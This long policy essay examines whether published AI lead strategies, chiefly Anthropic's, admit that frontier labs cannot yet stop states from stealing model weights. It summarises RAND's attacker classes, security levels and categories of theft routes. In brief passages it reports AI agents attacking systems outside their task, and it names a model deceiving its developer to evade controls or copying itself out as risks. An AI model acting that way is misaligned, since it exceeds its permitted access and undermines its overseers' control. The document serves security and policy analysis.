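# How candidly published AI lead strategies acknowledge the lab security gap

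## Model weights, state attackers and the RAND security levels

A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another in AI capability. Several published plans for the arrival of very powerful AI are lead-dependent, meaning they work only if the United States, a group of democracies or a company their writers consider responsible stays ahead of rival states. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, have put forward strategies that rely on a lead, and so have writers outside the industry.

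A rival can close a lead by building an equally good model or by stealing the leader's. The security gap is the difference between the protection a leading AI lab has and the protection it would need to stop a capable state from stealing its models. This gap matters to any plan that depends on a lead, because a lead is worth far less if a rival can copy the model in one operation instead of spending years on research to match it.

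### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer starts with a network whose numbers are more or less random, feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data, and has computers adjust the numbers a little at a time to improve the network's predictions. The result is a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model if they have enough computing power. Weight theft means copying the file without permission, by hacking, through an insider or by physical access.

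*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND whose vocabulary much of the later work borrows, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year) and a reported $78 million. The figure for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. A thief avoids the expense of training, data collection and research. Besides the weights, the thief needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which it may be possible to work out from the weights.

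*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, compares stolen weights with stolen research techniques. Weights give the thief a working model at once, with no further research, and can reveal some of the techniques behind it. Techniques help with every later model too, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. So a single theft of weights brings a rival level with the stolen model, and the leader could pull ahead again with the next one, provided the rival does not steal that as well.

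### Why the file is hard to lock away

Model weights are harder to protect than a sensitive document that can sit in a safe until someone needs it. They have to be in the memory of working processors every time the model answers a question, and most customers send their questions over the internet. A lab has to protect the weights everywhere they are used, because one careless copy in any setting undoes the protection of all the others. RAND distinguishes five such settings: training, research, the lab's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises.

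Encryption helps protect stored weights, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Confidential computing, in which hardware shields data even while a program uses it, would reduce that exposure. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND still judged it not ready for production.

Model weights are harder to isolate than most documents, but their size makes them easier to guard than ideas. The weights of leading models run to terabytes, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorize such a file or pass it on in conversation. It is also harder to move unnoticed. If a lab capped the outgoing connection at one megabyte per second, a single terabyte would take nearly twelve days to leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such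 caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Research techniques lack the protection of size. Participants in the workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held remarked that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models rest, could leak through a chat at a party.

### Thirty-eight routes

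To work out what protection would take, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts, among them national security officials and senior security staff from the labs, and searched the public record for real attacks. It arrived at 38 attack routes of nine kinds:

- running unauthorized code on the lab's systems
- misusing credentials
- undermining the access controls
- bypassing the access controls altogether
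- methods specific to AI, including distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and copies some of its abilities without taking its weights
- reaching data or networks by unusual means, such as eavesdropping
- physical intrusion
- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or placing an agent on the staff

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these attack routes somewhere. Defending well against one kind of attack doesn't protect a lab from the others, so a lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee.

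The experts scored how feasible each route was for attackers of different strength. They judged eight of the 38 likely infeasible for amateurs, criminals and lone insiders but feasible for states. A lab that plans only for the weaker attackers has no particular reason to defend against those eight, and RAND suspected that many companies had not considered them at all. The scores are pooled opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. But RAND had a reason to think the scores were too low, because many of the national security experts said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. For the same reason, a lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened.

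### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The classes describe single operations. The table gives the upper limits of each class, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

| Attacker class | People, time and budget for one operation | Level that should stop it |
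|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with few resources but real access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | SL4 |
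| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure that a state has built over decades | SL5 |

The same state can appear in both of the last two rows, depending on how much it wants the target. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year. OC5 covers only their handful of top-priority operations, each with ten times the people and a hundred times the money of a standard one. A lab at SL3 has prepared for criminal groups and disgruntled staff. At SL4 it has also prepared for the routine work of foreign intelligence services, but it could still lose its weights to a state that makes them a priority.

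This distinction is central to plans that depend on a lead. If the first country to build a certain model will gain a decisive advantage, its rivals have an excellent reason to make that model a top-priority target. Plans that assume such an advantage therefore imply OC5 attacks, which SL4 is not enough to stop.

RAND's definitions are also more cautious than the pairing of security levels with state operations suggests. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations", so some may still succeed. The SL5 definition is more tentative, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". RAND notes elsewhere that many attempts together have a better chance than any one of them. For illustration, if a lab had a 95 percent chance of defeating each standard operation, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty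 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

The required measures increase sharply with each level. At SL3, the lab cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, makes everyone else use software that resists copying, runs a program against insider threats and maintains two independent layers of security. At SL4, it builds the most critical safeguards into hardware instead of relying on software. It also needs four independent layers, because states may hold many zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. SL5 requires eight layers, protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence material, and a completely isolated network for all weights not in production use.

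RAND offers these lists as benchmarks and says explicitly that they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Nearly everyone it consulted agreed on SL1 and SL2, but experts disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are useful for identifying which attackers a lab has prepared for, but much less reliable for predicting whether a lab with the listed measures will keep its weights from being stolen.

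### What RAND called impossible

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and that the full set of measures would likely require help from the national security community. It did not call any other level impossible, but it warned that SL4 would reduce productivity considerably and might change how companies set up their data centers.

In its summary, RAND called it "currently not feasible" to protect models against the most capable attackers if those models interact with the internet. It estimated that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, and doubted that anyone would begin without prompting. Several of them did not exist as products, such as specialized hardware that would hold the weights and let only answers out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later wrote that, for research techniques, the highest levels involve personnel vetting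 to government standards and isolated, shielded facilities, some of which a company might not manage without government involvement.

### Work on the scale since 2024

The scale has changed little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five attacker classes and the five levels, which they rename WSL1 to WSL5 (W for weights). They also add a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for research insights. It could make sense for a lab to be at different levels on the two scales, for instance WSL4 and ISL2.

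Most of the effort has gone into making SL5 attainable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, proposes a national sprint toward it rather than leaving the work to the labs alone. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart described an SL5 Task Force of about 40 people from across the industry that aimed to give US labs the option of deploying SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports over 50 participants, including decision-makers at the labs, chip suppliers and data center operators. The Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* describes the group's aim as raising the odds that frontier labs are protected against state attacks by 2028, which implies that they are not yet protected.

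In May 2026 the Task Force's members turned the benchmark into a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps RAND's hedge, defining SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Two months later NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gave workshop slots to the SL5 work, a RAND standard for SL3, and a data center security framework from CAISI, the agency's own AI center. IAPS had pointed out that no security standard had been written for AI data centers, and these efforts would fill that gap.

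The only substantial revision to the 2024 verdict came in August 2026. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for SL5 facilities that run already trained models, and RAND now holds that proven technology is enough to build them. The design relies on strict partitioning, links that carry data in one direction only, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and urges interested parties to start detailed designs and prototypes.

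The blanket claim that SL5 is impossible is therefore out of date. But the new design covers only running finished models, under conditions that few commercial customers would accept. If a lab kept one copy of its weights in such a facility and served the public from another copy in an ordinary data center, attackers could still target the second copy.

### Safety frameworks and strategies

Labs mostly discuss the security of their weights in safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous model capabilities to required protections. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Typically, the lab names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon,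 and tests its models for them. If a model crosses the threshold, the lab must tighten security and limits on use, and it promises to halt deployment or development if it cannot. METR found measures for securing weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Most frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

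A strategy for winning or keeping a lead is an argument about who should be ahead, by how much and for what purpose, usually addressed to governments or the public. In a framework, a lab commits itself to particular protections and sometimes lists the attackers it does and does not promise to stop. Under a framework, the lab strengthens security when a model becomes dangerous in the wrong hands, but a lead depends on the best model, whether or not it is dangerous. If someone stole a model that crossed none of the framework's thresholds, the lab could be in full compliance and still lose the lead its strategy depended on.

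## How to judge whether a plan admits the gap

An author can rely on a lead and still be frank about how a rival might steal it. Checking this usually means reading a lab's strategy and its safety framework side by side. Six questions help, in this order:

1. Does the plan need a lead over a state?
2. Which attackers are in and out of scope of the matching security standard?
3. Does the author say how secure the lab is now?
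4. Is there a dated target for stopping states?
5. Does the admission appear in the strategy itself, or only in a technical appendix?
6. Does the author say what happens if theft succeeds?

This yardstick was created for this comparison. No standards body has endorsed it, and no lab has agreed to be judged by it. The answers don't add up to a score, but a strategy clearly does best when its author tells readers that a capable state could probably steal the weights today and that the lead would shrink if it did.

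### What counts as an answer

A plan needs a lead if it would fail once a rival state had an equally good model. If it would still work, the lead is only a preference and the other questions matter less. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is an easy case because it argues for policies that could lock in a 12-to-24-month lead over China.

An attacker is in scope if a security standard promises protection against it. The relevant standard is the one covering the model on which the lead depends, which may be unreleased. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the real risk to US interests is the theft of unreleased models. Strict protection for the public product would do little for the lead if a better model sat on a research cluster under looser rules.

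A useful statement about current security gives a date and a class of attacker, unlike "We take security seriously." Leaks and press reports are evidence of how secure a lab is, but they are not admissions by the lab. One example is the Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level three of five, summarized in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

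A dated target has to be a date by which protection will be in place, not a date for research into protection. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its public safety goals by launching a set of "moonshot" research projects. The security projects among them explore how to hold off the world's best-resourced attackers, but launching them doesn't establish when a state will be unable to take the weights. How long the work takes also matters. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that going from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months even as a top-priority government effort. A lab that started only when the decisive model was ready could be exposed for its whole lead.

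Where a plan admits the gap matters because politicians and journalists read strategies, and few of them will go on to a security appendix. If the only admission is in the appendix, they may think the lead is safer than the lab believes. A plain sentence in the strategy that points to the appendix would fix much of this.

It is also reasonable to expect a plan to prepare for a successful theft. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness for AI threats, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a very powerful model from an American developer. At a minimum, a plan should cover how the lab would notice the theft, whom it would tell, and whether it would still take time for safety work while a rival held the same model.

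### Candor and security are different things

The six questions measure candor, and a lab can be candid about having weak security. For example, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that Google DeepMind perhaps had the best security of any AI lab. Aschenbrenner credited the lab with admitting that it was still at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. A reader who marked DeepMind down for that admission would favor competitors that disclose less.

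A lab might also have excellent defenses and publish nothing about them, since details could help an attacker. That is a good reason to keep designs secret, but a weaker reason not to say which class of attacker the lab expects to stop. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from that statement that it couldn't find out by attempting an attack.

Rules can also discourage candor. Under Anthropic's older policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that one justification for the new policy was that the old one gave the company an incentive not to make such declarations. The same could happen with security if admitting a weakness obliges a lab to stop work, because the lab then has a reason not to look for one. A frank document with weak promises may therefore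 be more informative than a strict one, although its frankness doesn't make the model weights any safer.

### Common misreadings

A claim that a lab is "protected against most attackers" may not cover states. Most attackers are amateurs and criminals, so a lab could stop nearly all of them and still be vulnerable to the few states that a lead-dependent plan is about. The ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic first applied with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, has a similar limit. Under its policy of that month, Anthropic was to check whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers", and a reader who remembers only "highly protected" could wrongly think the company had promised that level of protection against states too.

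Making theft expensive is also different from preventing it. The first version of Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), required enough security that states could not steal certain weights "without significant expense". RAND's upper limit for the cost of a standard state operation is only about a twentieth of what Google spent on training Gemini Ultra, so a theft could be expensive by the standards of espionage and still cost far less than training the model.

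A company's recommendations to the industry can be mistaken for its own promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table with one column for the company's plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the industry column, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could automate AI research. The company column lists research projects on security, better logging of internal AI development and several other measures, but no such security level. The SL4 recommendation is therefore not an unconditional promise. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, though it makes separate commitments for when it can be confident that its competitors are following them. It also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

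Readers may also mistake a discussion of distillation for one of weight theft. Both let a rival benefit from someone else's model, but they require different defenses. A lab can fight distillation by spotting fraudulent accounts and restricting who may use its service, but these measures don't stop a bribed administrator from copying the weights. In *2028*, Anthropic names distillation, chip smuggling and the use of data centers abroad as ways Chinese labs keep up, but does not discuss stolen weights.

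### What theft does to a lead

The best argument that a lead could survive a theft is that the thief needs computing power and has stolen only one version of a model that its developer keeps improving.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues tell a version of this in *AI 2027* (2025). In their story, China is about six months behind and has around 12 percent of the world's AI computing power when it steals a model called Agent-2. China's leading AI company then rushes to get the model running efficiently. The theft narrows the American lead but doesn't end it, because the American developer already has three huge data centers full of Agent-2 copies producing training data, and within about a month it has a better model, Agent-3.

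There is evidence for the shortage of computing power in that story. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how many chips were in one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that it held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for such comparisons, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power.

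Horinger's capacity would have matched the world record in August 2024, when a Google site held it with about 80,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. The record has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, so the site is unlikely to catch up soon. The gap extends beyond this site, since Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026).

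But Horinger is only part of the computing power a Chinese thief could use. Remote access to foreign cloud services gives China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. China might hesitate to put stolen weights on machines that a foreign company controls, but it could move other work there and free its own chips. CFR, an American think tank, also calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

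Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a thief short of computing power could probably still run a stolen model. The shortage would limit how many copies the thief could run and how long each could work on a problem. That limit would be severe for replacing millions of office workers, but a modest number of copies might be enough for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory.

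How much the limit matters depends on where a model's ability comes from. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a future in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while labs use 100 times as much computing on each answer. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which was falling about fourfold a year. A thief who wanted to use the model as widely as people use the leading ones would spend much more on running it than they had saved on training. Ord also considers the case in which labs use the extra computing during training, for instance to produce better training data or to distill the results of long reasoning into a new model. The weights would then contain much of the benefit of that computing, and a thief would get it without paying for it.

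The argument that a stolen model is only a snapshot is weakest for a model that can do AI research. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe would not have helped China much. He fears the theft of an automated AI researcher, which China could immediately use to build its successors, and he thinks any US lead would then vanish. That seems too strong if China has far fewer chips, because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for running the automated researchers. Still, the US could no longer assume that China would be stuck with the model it stole.

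### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a country is 12 months ahead, its plan spends 6 of those months on safety work, and a rival has a 20 percent chance of stealing the weights each year. A 12-month lead is generous by recent standards. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In June 2026 the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article cites Stanford's AI Index as suggesting that the lead has largely gone.

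If the risk of theft is 20 percent each year and the years are independent, the chance of no theft in two years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which leaves a 36 percent chance of at least one. For a 95 percent chance of no theft in two years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 2.5 percent, which is a demanding target. Dean says a lab meets a security level if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating a matching class of attacker's attempt to steal the weights within two months. A lab that just met this standard would still have about a 26 percent chance of losing its weights in a year with six independent attempts.

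The least realistic part of the example is the assumption that the risk of theft is the same every year. A thief can choose when to act, so the risk would be highest when the model was most worth having. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership debates whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one, knowing that the lab will probably detect the first theft and tighten its security.

The damage a theft does also depends on its timing. This example assumes that the leader's best model does not improve during the six months of safety work, that the rival's own research continues at the leader's usual pace, and that the stolen model does not speed up that research. The rival then uses whichever model is better, the stolen one or its own.

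| When the rival copies the weights | Lead when safety work starts | Lead when safety work ends |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 months | 6 months |
| 9 months before safety work starts | 9 months | 6 months |
| 3 months before safety work starts | 3 months | 3 months |
| On the first day of safety work | None | None |
| Midway through safety work | 12 months | None |

The early theft makes no difference in the end, because the rival's own research overtakes the stolen model. A theft during the safety work removes the whole lead, because the leader has stopped advancing and the stolen snapshot doesn't go out of date. The snapshot argument is therefore weakest during the slowdown, when a plan that uses its lead to slow down most depends on it. Situational Awareness similarly argues that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, but a lead of one or two months leaves none.

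If the rival steals repeatedly, its best model is the last one it stole, and the lead in models shrinks to the time since that theft. With a theft every four months, the lead would swing between zero and four months and average two, however good the leader's research was. A 20 percent yearly risk implies about one theft every five years on average, so thefts this frequent would normally require a thief with lasting access, perhaps through an insider or an undetected foothold in the network. The leader would still have more chips and could run more copies of a model that both sides had. If it shut the thief out, its lead in models would take a year to grow back to 12 months, assuming the rival had learned nothing from the models it stole.

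## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead and what it says about theft

Anthropic's public strategy comes mostly from essays by Dario Amodei, its co-founder and chief executive, and from the company's proposals to the US government. Since 2024 Amodei has argued that democracies should reach very powerful AI before authoritarian states do, mainly by limiting China's supply of chips. The proposals cover model theft more than the essays do. In November 2026 the risk of theft also became a reason to delay training a model.

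### Entente and export controls

In the October 2024 essay Machines of Loving Grace, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would use this advantage to build military superiority, and it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Adversaries would become increasingly isolated until they were better off accepting the coalition's terms than competing. To gain the advantage, the coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Amodei did not include guarding the finished models in this list.

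The advantage has to last long enough for the bargain to work. A country with its own copy of the coalition's best model would have much less reason to accept terms, and military superiority would then depend on how many copies each side could run.

Amodei published On DeepSeek and Export Controls in January 2025, after new models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek had alarmed American investors. Amodei estimated that one of them came close to US models seven to ten months older. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips to make and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei concluded that export controls mattered more than anything else to whether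 this happened.

The argument assumes that China would catch up by building its own models. Export controls would also limit what a thief could do with a stolen model, but they can't prevent the theft, so the argument depends on a second assumption, that the weights won't be stolen.

Anthropic came closer to supplying that premise in March 2025, in its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Lab security was one of the main headings, alongside tighter export controls. Anthropic presented it as something the country still needed, and asked for classified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for industry staff, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. It also expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, which left less than two years to meet these requests.

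Amodei was blunter the same month in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, published as CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that China was known for large-scale industrial espionage and that AI companies like Anthropic were almost certainly targets. He was referring to techniques rather than model weights, and said that some of these secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million and that people trying to steal them might be succeeding. Still, few chief executives admit in public that a foreign state may already be stealing from their industry.

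### A buffer to spend on caution

Amodei gave the lead a more definite purpose in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI and how to start addressing them, he argued that democracies should refuse to sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centers to the Chinese Communist Party. He expected this to slow autocracies down for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first. His main defenses against autocracies do not include lab security, although a plan to use a lead for caution is especially vulnerable to theft, as the worked example showed.

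Amodei returned to the subject in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which imagines a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind and compares them to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had by then shown that AI models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence". If that is right, a state would mount one of the top-priority operations in RAND's highest class against targets like these.

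The essay's fifth section, on securing leadership by democracies, again proposes a global coalition, in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Amodei calls US export controls a major contributor to the American lead and supports two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step toward tightening them. Members would also defend one another with AI-led cyberdefenses, drones, classified computing power and shared intelligence. Amodei doesn't mention weight theft in this section, though it would fit under mutual defense.

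Amodei discusses weight security in the first section instead, in a list of rules for AI companies. He writes that developers "must have strong security standards that protect their model weights", should test their own defenses regularly, and should work with the government against "major threat actors". But someone who read only the section on geopolitics could conclude that chips are the only thing a rival lacks.

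In July, Amodei restated the fear behind the strategy while denying that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) describes the primary concern as authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the US and using them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. To show that the US government shares the concern, Amodei quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris in 2025 that such regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their military and intelligence capabilities. Vance mentions theft, but Amodei's own description of the danger is about what those governments might build.

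### Theft as a reportable incident

Anthropic (2026) went further in its Advanced AI Framework, which it published in June and wrote mainly for the US federal government. The framework would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Four kinds of event would count as a "critical safety incident". The first is "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" or malicious tampering with them, so a theft would count even if nobody had yet used the stolen model to hurt anyone. The others are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

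The developer would have to tell a government agency within 15 days of discovering an incident or learning facts that gave it good reason to believe one had occurred. Other federal agencies and the national laboratories would receive the report, but it would be exempt from public records laws. The agency could seek fines from a developer that failed to report. The news would reach the people who most need it, since the government would have to decide whether American labs could still go slowly. Fifteen days is short compared with a lead of several months, but the requirement's weak point is that a lab can't report a theft it never notices.

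Anthropic also says plainly that model weights are "high-value targets, including for sophisticated state actors", and that a model "is not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied". Developers would need a security program that covers the weights, the systems for training and running models, partners' access and internal development. They would describe the program to the public in general terms and to the agency in detail. They would also hire or assign people to try to break in, then tell the agency what categories of problems were found and how far the repairs had progressed.

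The security provisions require a program to be robust to outside and insider threats and "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but none specifies a RAND level or requires protection against state attackers. For a model that could decide a contest between states, that standard ought to require such protection, but a company could argue otherwise. Specifying a level would have settled the matter, and Anthropic could have used the one in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which recommends roughly SL4 to the industry for models that could automate AI research.

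The framework also has a different purpose from the essays. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make any of these worse, but not the risk of losing a lead to China. In the framework, Anthropic wants to prevent theft because of the damage a stolen model could do, and readers have to connect this to the democratic lead themselves.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

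By September 2026 Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes this to two developments. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and that democracies coordinate to limit the pace of AI and try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

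Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Refusing to build AI, in Amodei's view, deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes the international step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still rules out stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

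The figures in the two essays are hard to reconcile unless China slows down as well. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might buy "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable. In the sequel, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei puts American companies "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". A delay of one or two years is longer than that lead. It would leave the US in front only if China agreed to slow down too, or if export controls held it back by a similar amount. (The Marines in the June essay had a three-year advantage, at least three times what Amodei thinks the US usually has.)

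Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes a stronger version of this objection. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the US resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

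According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the US has other ways to slow China down, must weigh the worry against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress for three bills, adding the Chip Security bill to the two from June. The weak part of his answer is the claim that the US is far enough ahead. The US can rely on its lead only while it has one, and a theft could end that lead without any warning from the usual measures of Chinese progress, such as chip production or the quality of published models.

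One of Amodei's proposals would make good security more valuable. Under a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. If a state stole the model on the first day, it could use the copy for AI research at once, while the developer waited two or three months. The state's shortage of chips would limit how much it gained. But Lifland estimates that applying the rule to every improvement would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, so the state would not need to gain much to cancel the benefit.

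Amodei's proposals do address security. In the passages Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess security risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Amodei is also open to letting the government block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in "safety and security". Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei prefers this approach to the other one he considers for slowing AI down, which is limiting computing power for research.

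### The six-week delay

Anthropic had already applied such a condition to itself. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic had raised its standard for training its next generation of models, and that its security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) did not meet that standard at the time. The company therefore delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

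The pretraining delay is easy to confuse with two others. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson conflates these delays, describing the six weeks as a postponed release. The difference matters for theft because someone can steal a finished model that hasn't been released, but nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. Delaying pretraining protects only the future model, however. The weights of Anthropic's existing models still have only the security that was in place when the company decided its next model needed better.

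In the paragraph announcing the delay, Anthropic names no attacker and mentions China only as a competitor, to show how much six weeks can matter in a close race. Its prospectus for its stock market listing was a little more specific. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen safeguards against weight theft. This is presumably the same delay, but EconoTimes doesn't report who the thief might be. Better protection would also help against criminals, dishonest employees or a model that tried to copy itself out, so the delay alone doesn't show that Anthropic was preparing for Chinese intelligence. The general public may not have heard about theft at all. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training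 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives the reason only as safety.

Six weeks is also very little time to prepare for attacks by a state. Dean estimated that going from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months. In six weeks a lab could perhaps remove unnecessary access and improve its monitoring, but it could hardly replace its hardware or build an isolated network. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The announcement of the delay doesn't specify which attackers the new protections have to stop, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether Anthropic ought to be satisfied.

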